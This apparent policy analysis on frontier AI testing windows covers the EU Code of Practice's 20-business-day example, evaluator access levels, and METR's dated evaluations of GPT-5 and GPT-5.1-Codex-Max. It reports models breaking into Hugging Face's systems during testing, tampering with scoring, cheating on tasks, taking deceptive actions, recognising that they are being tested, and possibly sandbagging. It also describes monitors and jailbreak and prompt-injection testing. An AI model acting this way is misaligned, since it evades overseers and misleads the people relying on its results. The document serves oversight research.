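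Testing took up only part of those 27 days. On 18 August, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra workloads were still on hold until they could move to more secure computers, and the company was moving safety work first. Outsiders can't tell how many days of evaluation OpenAI lost as a result. The same statement contains one exact duration, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. During the pause, staff strengthened and attacked the company's research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI paused in response to particular events and did not promise the same pause for every new model.

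One of those events was a security breach in July 2026. During safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. A model can evidently do damage before its release, while the developer is testing it or using it internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, readers need to know how long a company tested a model before its own staff started using it, as well as before launch.

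OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, each have a section on internal deployment. OpenAI could answer the question in such a section by giving only the day testing of a version began and the day staff could first use it for ordinary work.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has set a number of days for one kind of internal use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November 2026, and Lotz (2026) reported on it the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI and describes first steps that Anthropic is taking on its own.

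One step is a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. The company is adopting the rule as an experiment, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones.

The rule sets a minimum wait of 14 days but doesn't require Anthropic to test the model for all 14 days. The wait would be a convenient time for testing, but Anthropic may also use the model for safety research or for writing ordinary software. Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, enough for four full rounds of testing under the invented figures used earlier.

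To check that Anthropic keeps to the rule, an outsider would need to know when training ended and when capabilities research with the model began. The end of training can be ambiguous because developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run. If Anthropic counts from an early checkpoint and changes the model on day ten, the version its researchers receive on day fifteen will be only five days old.

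Amodei suggests that a law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. He would also require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. That would create an occasion for testing before internal use, but a company could complete the assessment in an afternoon unless the law also set a minimum duration.

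Critics quickly responded to the length of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six Claude generations away from an AI it can no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days, which he considers hopelessly little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less critical. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

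Anthropic had also delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, that delay postpones the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. On these estimates, the two-week measure has a far larger effect than the six-week one if Anthropic keeps applying it. What a company stops doing during a period matters more than how long the period lasts, and what testers can do during a testing window likewise matters more than the window's length.

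### When days are a poor measure of testing

OpenAI's reply about automation raises a fair objection to counting days. If a program can now do in an afternoon what took a team a month, a company may do more testing in a week than it once did in half a year, and a long window might only mean that the testing was slow.

The objection is right for a fixed set of tests with automatic scoring. SimpleQA, one of the tests in the o3 card, has four thousand factual questions. A person who needed two minutes to mark each answer would take about 17 working days to mark them all. A program that compares the answers with a key can finish within hours, and three more weeks would not improve the result. The same holds for the standard tests of refusals and known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). For these tests, a company should report the number of questions and attempts,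 and the number of days hardly matters.

Automation is also doing work that used to need creative people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks able to get past the classifiers guarding the company's models against misuse for biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such jailbreaks, for the period from 20 April to 11 September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of all the participants, and Anthropic recorded it as completed on 6 October. Hundreds of people take part in the bounty programme, so this is strong evidence that a machine can replace a great deal of human probing.

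However, this evidence is about a well-defined task. The system searches for a prompt that gets forbidden material past a particular guard, and it can detect when it has succeeded. Anthropic had set the goal on 19 February and met it almost eight months later. Once such a system exists, the company can run it on the next model in days, but only because of months of earlier work. A card that gives only the final running time omits that preparation, just as a card that gives only the access window omits the pauses.

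Looking for dangers that nobody has described yet takes longer than running existing tests. The GPT-4o red teamers worked in four phases, and OpenAI built several of its automated tests from what they found. A company can quickly rerun last year's tests on a new model and still miss an ability that last year's model didn't have. The GPT-4 testers who found dangerous abilities after two months might have found them sooner with today's tools, which exist partly because testers had that much time.

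Evaluators also need new tests when models become too capable for the old ones. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would speed up the design of the test, but it would also let a model with strong hacking skills probe other people's software, shortly after the Hugging Face breach had shown the danger of doing so.

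Expert probing can be only partly sped up. A virologist who questions a model about a dangerous procedure has to read the answer, judge whether it would work in a laboratory and think of the next question. An AI assistant can save hours by sorting the transcripts and flagging the worrying ones. But if only one expert on the project can recognise a subtle error, the work can go no faster than that expert can review the answers. Adding experts helps less when each question depends on the last answer than when the questions are independent.

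Studies with human subjects are the hardest to shorten. In an uplift study, one group of volunteers attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and the researchers compare the results. If the task takes people three weeks, the study takes at least three weeks, even if all the volunteers work at the same time and a program marks their work.

A minimum number of days therefore protects the testing that automation does not speed up. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier models in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, so that a company would not fall behind its rivals by being careful.

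## The European benchmark of 20 business days

On 10 July 2025, less than three months after Adler's proposal, the European Commission received the final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets a numerical minimum. According to the Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*.

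### The wording, and how firmly it binds

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists what a company has to give the people who test its model: access to the model, information about it, time, and resources such as computing power and staff. The time must be enough to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests, given the risk, the method and how new the method is. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that is "appropriate for most systemic risks" and most "model evaluation methods".

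The words "for example" make the 20 business days an illustration of the duty, which is to give testers enough time for competent work. Ten days might be enough for a small test that the team has run many times, and 20 might be too few for an untried method. However, the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, which suggests that fewer than 20 business days will usually not be enough. A company that allows one week would have to explain why its case differs from most others. Charnock and colleagues overstate the provision when they write that the Code "requires" at least 20 business days for most evaluations, though they describe it more accurately elsewhere in the same paper.

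It is also unclear whether the 20 business days can include preparation before evaluators receive the model. The listed tasks include designing and adapting tests, and evaluators can do part of that work in advance. A company could argue that one week of preparation and three weeks with the model add up to 20 business days. The Code sets no separate minimum for the access window.

### Internal teams, external evaluators and the exceptions

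Appendix 3.4 applies to a company's own testers, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to external evaluators, who must receive adequate "access, information, time, and other resources" on the same terms. The example of 20 business days therefore covers both groups.

A company does not need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario, must score at most negligibly higher on simple benchmarks, and must have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. This could cover a minor update, but not a model that sets new records on dangerous tasks.

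In the second case, the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Once a company has found an evaluator, neither exception gives it a reason to allow only three days, because neither is about the length of a test. The Code exempts "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones at set points during training, from everything in Appendix 3, but these tests don't replace the full assessment before release.

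These provisions bind only the companies that signed the Code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, and Meta had announced that it would not sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them but sets no number of days. Under the Code's terms, adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

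CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond industry practice at the time. This is clearly true of testing time, since METR had five working days with the released line of o1-preview and seven days with GPT-4.5.

### What a signatory has to report

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The required contents cover the seven disclosure items unevenly:

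| Disclosure item | Required in the report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Dates and unit of time | The "access and other resources" each group received; no dates or unit specified |
| Active testing time | Not specified |
| Checkpoint tested | How the scores compare across versions of the model |
| Depth of access | Yes, for internal teams and external evaluators |
| What was limited or refused | Not specified |
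| Lead time | Whether and how outside findings informed the decision to release; no dates |
| Who could edit the findings | Available outside reports, with evaluators keeping control over publication |

Appendix 3.5 lists time as one of the resources, so a company could hardly leave it out of its description, though "several weeks" might be specific enough. The external evaluators may also send their part of this information directly to the AI Office, so the Office could learn about short access from the evaluators themselves.

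The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary need contain only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. A company can therefore tell the AI Office how long each evaluator had, leave this out of the system card and still comply with the Code.

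Even the AI Office may not learn how long testing lasted until after a model is released. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version. The interim version must justify the release but need not describe the evaluators' access. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office learned that an evaluator had only three days to test it.

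The Code's rules on publishing findings are firmer for tests after release than for tests before it. Companies must give some outside evaluators free access to released models, and may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. For tests before release, the Code protects evaluators' control over publication only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A contract like OpenAI's, which requires written approval before publication, could leave them with little control.

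### Enforcement up to late 2026

Malta's data protection authority gives the timetable for enforcing the Act in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them for new models from August 2026, and will be able to do so for older ones from August 2027. By the end of 2026 it had held these powers for only a few months, and there seems to be no public case in which it penalised a company for giving evaluators too little time. The Commission has not announced any amendment to the 20-day provision.

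Under the Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. In June 2026, eleven months after the Code was published, the AI Office was still asking experts what this should mean in practice. That month the Commission published a *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop on how independent and how well qualified external evaluators must be.

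The Commission was also drafting rules for its own tests. In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed provisions that would give the Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers that host it, along with every level of access the company's employees have. These powers would not directly benefit private evaluators, but they would let the Commission check a company's results if the outside test was short.

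### AEF-1, a standard from the evaluators

Evaluators have their own standard, which contains the same number. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the network's public launch, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. That standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, by Conrad Stosz and 25 co-authors, dated December 2025. As quoted by miclchen, it states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially novel.

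AEF-1 is narrower than the Code, whose example covers most risks and methods. AEF-1 ties the figure to new kinds of system and qualifies it with "often". An evaluator who tests a slightly improved model with existing tools could accept less time and still follow AEF-1.

The basic condition for access is that evaluators get enough to assess the property they are testing. Charnock and colleagues report that this can include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything), facts about the training process and data, and the developer's earlier test results and known weaknesses. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. A customer who can fine-tune a model can also train away its refusals, so testing only the original version would miss some of the risk of releasing it.

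Charnock and colleagues also point out that a developer and an evaluator who follow a common standard spend less of the available period negotiating. They suggest that developers appoint one employee as the evaluators' contact, as firms in other industries do for their auditors.

Developers' own guidance is more conditional. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", to supplement the developer's internal ones.

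### Three dimensions and three access levels

A requirement for "appropriate" access doesn't specify what access a company should give. Charnock and colleagues try to make this more specific by separating three things an evaluator can have more or less of: access to the model, information about it, and time.

In their lists, even black-box access can include a helpful-only version of the model, the raw chain of thought, several checkpoints, and the ability to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers.

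Information covers training data, the set-up in which the company will deploy the model, internal test results and safeguards. For each, the paper distinguishes three degrees of disclosure. For internal test results, the lowest is a bare assertion by the company, for instance that its findings don't conflict with the evaluator's. At the middle degree, the company describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, it hands over full reports and transcripts, so the evaluator can see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

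The authors then combine the dimensions into access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints and a helpful-only version | Minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | Adds internal test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
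| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal activity and unrestricted ways of retraining it | Adds data composition, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release decision depends on the test |

An evaluator may want to know whether a model can break into a computer network. At AL1, the evaluator can watch it try and read its reasoning when it fails. At AL2, the evaluator can also train it on examples of successful attacks and see whether it still fails. At AL3, the evaluator can also check the model's internals during a failure for signs that it is holding back.

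A company may choose different levels for different dimensions, but the dimensions affect one another. An evaluator with four days can't read several hundred pages of internal test reports, so shortening the window also makes the information a company shares less useful.

AL3 was still largely hypothetical when the paper came out in January 2026. The paper reported no known case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed commercial model. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an August technical report on a confidential test of Google's Gemini noted that evaluators almost never receive the weights of a proprietary model. AL3 doesn't strictly require handing over weights, since a developer can let outsiders study a model's internals while keeping the model on its own servers. The paper describes AL2 as clearly within reach already.

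The time column is the weakest part of the scheme. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum, so time doesn't distinguish them. The paper says that evaluators at AL1 have too little time to repeat tests or design their own, but it also argues that 20 business days is enough for both. It matches AL1 to the Code's "best practice", which means the way of assessing risks that developers generally accept as best. Yet it reports that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, so even the lowest level sets a minimum well above what some leading developers were giving.

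### The evidence that short tests find only obvious problems

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks "can often only identify obvious vulnerabilities". They cite two reports for this rather than measurements of their own. METR's report on o3 describes the limits of three weeks' work, and in their joint report on o1, the two government institutes expected clearer conclusions from longer tests. These are informed judgements by evaluators whose testing time had just ended, but their organisations would benefit from longer access, and neither report compares a short test with a long one of the same model.

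METR's own work on o3 is a partial counterexample, since METR caught the model tampering with the scoring in those three weeks. Three weeks can evidently be enough for some non-obvious findings, at least for an experienced team with tasks ready to run.

Evaluators could test the claim with records they probably already keep. If they reported the date of each finding and the model's best score at the end of each week, readers could see when the score stopped rising. A plateau after ten business days would suggest that 20 is more than that kind of test needs, while a score still rising on the last day would suggest that 20 is too few.

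### Where the number comes from

The Code gives no source or calculation for its figure of 20 business days. AEF-1 has the same figure, but this is weak confirmation because AEF-1 came out five months later and may have taken the number from the Code. Charnock and colleagues take their figure from the Code, and one of them, Aidan Homewood, also co-wrote AEF-1.

The UK AI Security Institute's working plan provides a better check. Its lightest tests and the manual elicitation that follows a worrying result together take two to four weeks, and 20 business days is the top of that range. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that 20 business days is about right for a standard evaluation with one follow-up. That leaves no time for the institute's third stage, the longer expert work on the most serious cases.

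Twenty business days doesn't suit every method equally well. It is more than an automated question set needs, but it leaves a three-week study with volunteers only one week for set-up and analysis. The drafters allow for such differences by making the duty depend on the method and its novelty, but they give no second example, so 20 is the only figure anyone quotes.

### Longer windows and older checkpoints

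The most practical objection to a long window is that the model keeps changing. If an evaluator needs 20 business days with the version the public will get, the developer has to finish that version at least four weeks before the release and then stop changing it. This is technically possible, but it puts the company at a commercial disadvantage, because it holds back a finished product for a month while its rivals release theirs. A company that won't accept the delay can still offer 20 business days, but only with an unfinished model.

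McCaslin and colleagues address this problem through reporting. In their STREAM standard, they ask developers to state which version they tested and, if it was an earlier one, how it may differ from the release. But the standard has no item on how much time outside testers had, and its first version covers only benchmark tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the standard to compare three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, all published before it.

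*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes writing down the terms, duration and renewal of outside testers' access, sharing them with everyone taking part, and setting them for several years. The paper applies this to Kenya's part in an international exercise on testing AI agents, for which the public record gives neither the duration nor the renewal terms. Multi-year access would also help with changing models, because evaluators could keep their tools working from one version to the next.

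When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, the Code requires it to leave a safety margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", so the margin should be wider if the company tested an early checkpoint rather than the final one. Once a model is on the market, the company must complete a full new assessment before it releases any deliberate change that materially undermines the original safety justification.

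Charnock and colleagues concede that a model may change too much over 20 business days, and offer no direct remedy. But one follows from their own AL1, which includes access to several checkpoints. The evaluators can build and debug their tests on an early version and save the last days for the final candidate, much as METR did with o1-preview. An invented example, with testing that ends on a Friday and a release the following Monday, shows the difference this makes:

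| Arrangement | Business days of testing | Time from receiving the last version tested to release |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint for 5 business days | 5 | 7 calendar days |
| One checkpoint for 20 business days | 20 | 28 calendar days |
| An early version for 15 business days, then the final candidate for 5 | 20 | 7 calendar days |

With the invented figures used earlier (two days per round, and one day each for set-up and write-up), the split arrangement allows seven rounds on the early version and two on the final candidate. An evaluator who had only the final candidate, for five days, would get one round. Under the split arrangement, however, any behaviour the model picks up late in training is tested only in the last two rounds, and the developer still has to stop changing the model a week before launch. If a system card reported only "20 business days", readers could not tell the second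 arrangement from the third.

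## GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: two evaluations with published dates

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four weeks after the European Commission received the Code of Practice. METR spent about three weeks testing the model before its release, about as long as it had spent on o3, but was much more confident in its conclusions about GPT-5. In November, METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and published a dated log of the work.

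GPT-5 is a family of models in which a router sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. METR tested gpt-5-thinking, but its report didn't make this clear. Lucas Sato of METR agreed in a comment on the forum LessWrong that it would have been good to specify the model, and pointed readers to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which names it.

### What "3 weeks" measures

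OpenAI states in the card that METR's work "spanned 3 weeks". That is 15 working days, five fewer than the European benchmark. The card doesn't give the date METR first had the model, but Sato writes that METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August. METR's work began around Monday 14 July if the three weeks ended with that report, or on Thursday 17 July if they ended the day before the release.

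METR may have had the model for longer than it worked on it. To give METR 20 business days before the release, OpenAI would have had to hand over a checkpoint by Thursday 10 July. The figures below assume that it did so on exactly that day:

| Question | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| How long before the release did outsiders first have the model? | 10 July to 7 August | 28 calendar days |
| Did the window meet the European benchmark? | 10 July to 6 August, both included | 20 business days |
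| How much time could go into the interim report? | 10 July to 1 August, both included | 17 business days |
| How long did OpenAI have the interim results? | 1 to 7 August | 6 calendar days |

Only the last row does not depend on the assumed start date. The other rows show that the same evaluation could honestly be reported as lasting 28 days, 20 days, 17 days or "about three weeks". Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. For GPT-5, exceeding 20 business days would have required a start before 10 July.

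The six days between the interim report and the release included a weekend, which left OpenAI three full working days to react. According to the card, METR thought even its first day of access came too late for some purposes. If it had found a significant risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can sabotage research while only employees use it, and thieves can steal its weights before launch. An earlier report would have helped with the launch decision but not with those dangers.

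### What METR received

METR needed access to the model to measure its capabilities. To help METR judge whether those measurements were misleading, OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning in some of the tests, all the key background information METR requested, and answers to what METR calls an assurance checklist.

The checklist is a set of questions about how the company trained the model and what its own staff know about it. OpenAI's card summarises some of the answers. The right-hand column below adds the error that each answer is meant to exclude:

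| METR's assumption | What OpenAI asserted | The error if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not teach the model to mislead testers | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The reasoning looks harmless because the model has learned to make it look harmless |
| The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | The measured abilities fit the trend expected from the increase in training compute, and the reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model is too skilled for METR's methods to catch |
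| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers have seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improves performance | METR's agent software was weak, and the score is far too low |

The last answer can save an evaluator a lot of time. METR could have tried prompts and agent designs for another month without learning whether a better one existed, but OpenAI's staff could say in a sentence whether they knew of one.

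These are a company's statements about its own product, which is their obvious weakness. Charnock and colleagues cite one of them, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, as an example of their lowest degree of disclosure. The answers also cover only what OpenAI knew, so "no known technique" would be true but of little use if nobody at the company had tried a powerful technique.

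A written answer is still more useful than no answer, because it commits the company to a specific claim that an employee can point to if they know it is false. The practice also continued with GPT-5.6 Sol, when METR (2026) received updated answers to a later questionnaire for its test.

### What METR concluded about GPT-5

METR judged it unlikely that gpt-5-thinking would make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or that it could significantly mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development. It also judged "rogue replication" unlikely. This is when a model obtains the money and computers it needs to run without human control and avoids being shut down. METR added that these conclusions would probably hold for better models, as long as the improvement was no larger than the step from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

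METR's main measurement was a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, but METR considered even the top of that range far below what the three dangers would require. It also checked whether its tests still included tasks too hard for the model. The model failed at least seven tasks on every attempt, and METR was confident that these failures reflected real limits of the model and not faults in the tests.

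METR had another AI model check the reasoning from 789 runs for signs of sandbagging, and it found no clear evidence. METR's staff then read some of the reasoning and noticed that gpt-5-thinking sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it identified the exact METR task, though in others it guessed the wrong organisation. The AI review also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

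METR took no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results. METR thought this very unlikely for gpt-5-thinking, but that judgment relied partly on OpenAI's answers to its questions. It expects to need much more rigorous methods as models approach dangerous capability levels, perhaps including fine-tuning the model to bring out abilities it might be hiding.

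Its work covered only risks from a model acting autonomously. OpenAI gave the questions about biological weapons and hacking to other groups.

In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Beth Barnes, who heads METR, credited the improvement over earlier evaluations to "increased access (plus improved evals science)" and did not mention time. By METR's count, it had also had three weeks with o3, but its conclusion then was far more guarded. The two evaluations are good evidence that a system card can report the same number of weeks for two tests of very different value, though they are not a controlled comparison because METR's methods had improved in between.

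### The other testers in the GPT-5 card

OpenAI's card describes many outside tests besides METR's, with very uneven detail:

| Tester | Time | Version or access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 3 weeks | gpt-5-thinking, with reasoning in some tests |
| Microsoft AI Red Team | "Several weeks" | Multiple checkpoints, not named |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours over 1 week | OpenAI's programming interface (API) |
| SecureBio | Not given | Versions labelled 13 July and 26 July, the later one helpful-only |
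| Apollo Research | Not given | gpt-5-thinking and a helpful-only version; rate-limited access to reasoning |
| Pattern Labs | Not given | gpt-5-thinking |
| CAISI | Not given | "Early access" to gpt-5-thinking |
| UK AISI | Not given | Early access, plus prototype safeguards and non-public documents |

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, is the only one of the eight with both a period and a number of hours. The card also describes a campaign in which OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks over 10 days. They worked about 380 hours in total, which is about 20 hours each, or two hours a day. Without the hours, "ten days of testing by 19 experts" would be accurate, but most readers would imagine several times as much work.

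SecureBio's version labels allow a rough estimate of its testing time even without a stated duration. If they give the day OpenAI saved each version, SecureBio had at most 18 business days with the 13 July version before the release, and at most eight with the helpful-only one. The labels also suggest that nearly two weeks of training separate the two versions, which makes their scores harder to compare. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the ordinary version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%, though one would expect a model that never refuses to do at least as well. The further training might explain part of the gap, but o3 shows a similar gap on the same test, 58.3% against 46.0%. The training that removes refusals may also remove some ability, in which case tests of a helpful-only model can underestimate the danger.

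OpenAI reports that Apollo's testing covered 26 evaluations and more than 4,600 samples, but not how long it took. Apollo found deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, half the rate for o3. Knowing the duration would mainly help readers judge how long Apollo had to invent new scenarios, which is especially important because the model often reasoned about what the tests were for.

OpenAI gives no testing durations for the two government institutes, although UK AISI had some of the deepest access. UK AISI could study the design of OpenAI's safeguards, so it could look for weaknesses more easily than a criminal could. It found several ways around the model's refusals, one of which also got past every other layer of protection. On the day of the release, OpenAI wrote that this one "is being patched". OpenAI also planned to fix some of FAR.AI's findings after launch. By contrast, two outside groups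 that spent two weeks on prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in material that a model reads) reported 47 findings, and OpenAI put some fixes in place before the release. Dates for the reports would show whether the unfinished fixes were harder or the testers had been given less time.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, day by day

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a model for long programming tasks. OpenAI announced it on 19 November 2025 in OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025). METR evaluated it "over two weeks" and lists the steps:

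| Date in November 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| Wednesday 5 | METR gets a version of it with visible reasoning, and sends OpenAI the assurance checklist |
| Friday 7 | METR receives another checkpoint |
| Monday 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical parts of the checklist |
| Tuesday 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the checkpoint of 7 November is final |
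| Wednesday 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint, and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| Friday 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| Wednesday 19 | OpenAI releases the model |

METR had nine business days from the first checkpoint to the preliminary report, and 11 to the eve of the release. But METR collected the results in its report after the warning of 12 November, except where the report clearly refers to an early checkpoint. Counting that Wednesday, it had three business days before the preliminary report and five before the release. "Two weeks" accurately describes the evaluation, but only the dated list shows that the main results come from less than half of that time.

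METR could recover because its main test is largely automatic. A program runs the model on 170 tasks, and staff don't have to create anything new to run it again. The slower work was harder to repeat. METR had read through many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint to find out whether the model or the task was at fault. An early checkpoint also made three of the five attempts at each of two long projects that staff score by hand, and produced 11 of the 31 transcripts of AI research tasks in which METR studied the reasoning. So part of the evidence about the released model comes from a version a few days older. METR also doesn't specify whether OpenAI fixed the model itself or only the system METR used to access it.

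GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in the same report. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14, which METR counted as failures. METR estimated that counting them as successes and also removing seven faulty tasks would have raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which it still considered far from dangerous.

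METR saw less of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning than of GPT-5's. It studied 81 transcripts, about a tenth as many as the 789 GPT-5 runs it had reviewed in August. The version with visible reasoning came without zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep prompts and answers. METR doesn't say this is why it studied fewer transcripts, but evaluators have good reason not to run secret tasks on a system that stores them, since a later model might be trained on them. METR hoped to study the reasoning in all its main tests in future.

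METR also did not assess the model's alignment, its usefulness for weapons or other misuse, or its ability to persuade. It dropped a general assessment of whether the model might sabotage work inside an AI company, which it had included for GPT-5. METR thought a convincing answer to that question might require much deeper cooperation with the developer than it had here.

### Is a shorter window defensible for a small improvement?

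METR's case for a lighter test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depends on its earlier evaluation of GPT-5. In August it concluded that GPT-5 was far from dangerous and that a model a limited step beyond it would be too, so in November it only had to show that Codex-Max was such a step. By the central estimates, time horizon rose about 50% from o3 to GPT-5 and about 18% from GPT-5 to Codex-Max. The confidence intervals for GPT-5 and Codex-Max overlap heavily, but METR points out that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike, so the comparison is more certain than either estimate.

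METR also projected the growth of time horizons in OpenAI's models, based on several years of data. Allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models in internal use about two months before release, it calculated an aggressive upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. Most ways of doing the calculation gave results below 20 hours, a level METR still considered too low for the dangers it was studying. With that much margin, a measurement error of an hour or two does not change the conclusion, and a few days of testing can be enough.

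Somebody has to decide that an improvement is small before the test that is supposed to establish this. METR recognised a version of this problem in its own definition of "incremental", which was circular because it depended partly on how much a model's abilities grew. It decided to define the term in future by inputs such as calendar time and computing power, which a developer knows before training ends but an outsider has to take on trust.

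Codex-Max also had one feature that was not obviously incremental. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes it as the company's first model trained for "compaction", which lets it continue a task over millions of tokens, beyond the amount of text it can hold at once. This matters because a time horizon measures a model's ability to do long, independent work. METR tried agent software with automatic compaction, as well as OpenAI's own Codex software, and both seemed to do worse than METR's usual set-up. With the Codex software, the estimated horizon was under an hour. But METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent far less effort refining the compaction software than its own. More time would probably have helped most with testing compaction.

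On balance, the short window was defensible for the narrow question METR asked, but would not have been for the questions it left out. It was defensible because a close predecessor had recently been tested thoroughly and the measured ability was far below the dangerous level. That gap will not last if models keep improving. A developer who offers a short window should also deliver a stable checkpoint at the start of it, because losing three days to a bug is much more serious in a two-week evaluation than in a month-long one. Charnock and colleagues would still reject the short window, since their minimum of 20 business days covers minor updates too.

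### The seven disclosure items, filled in

For GPT-5, the table combines OpenAI's card with Sato's comments. The entries for Codex-Max come from METR's report and the release date.

| Item | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
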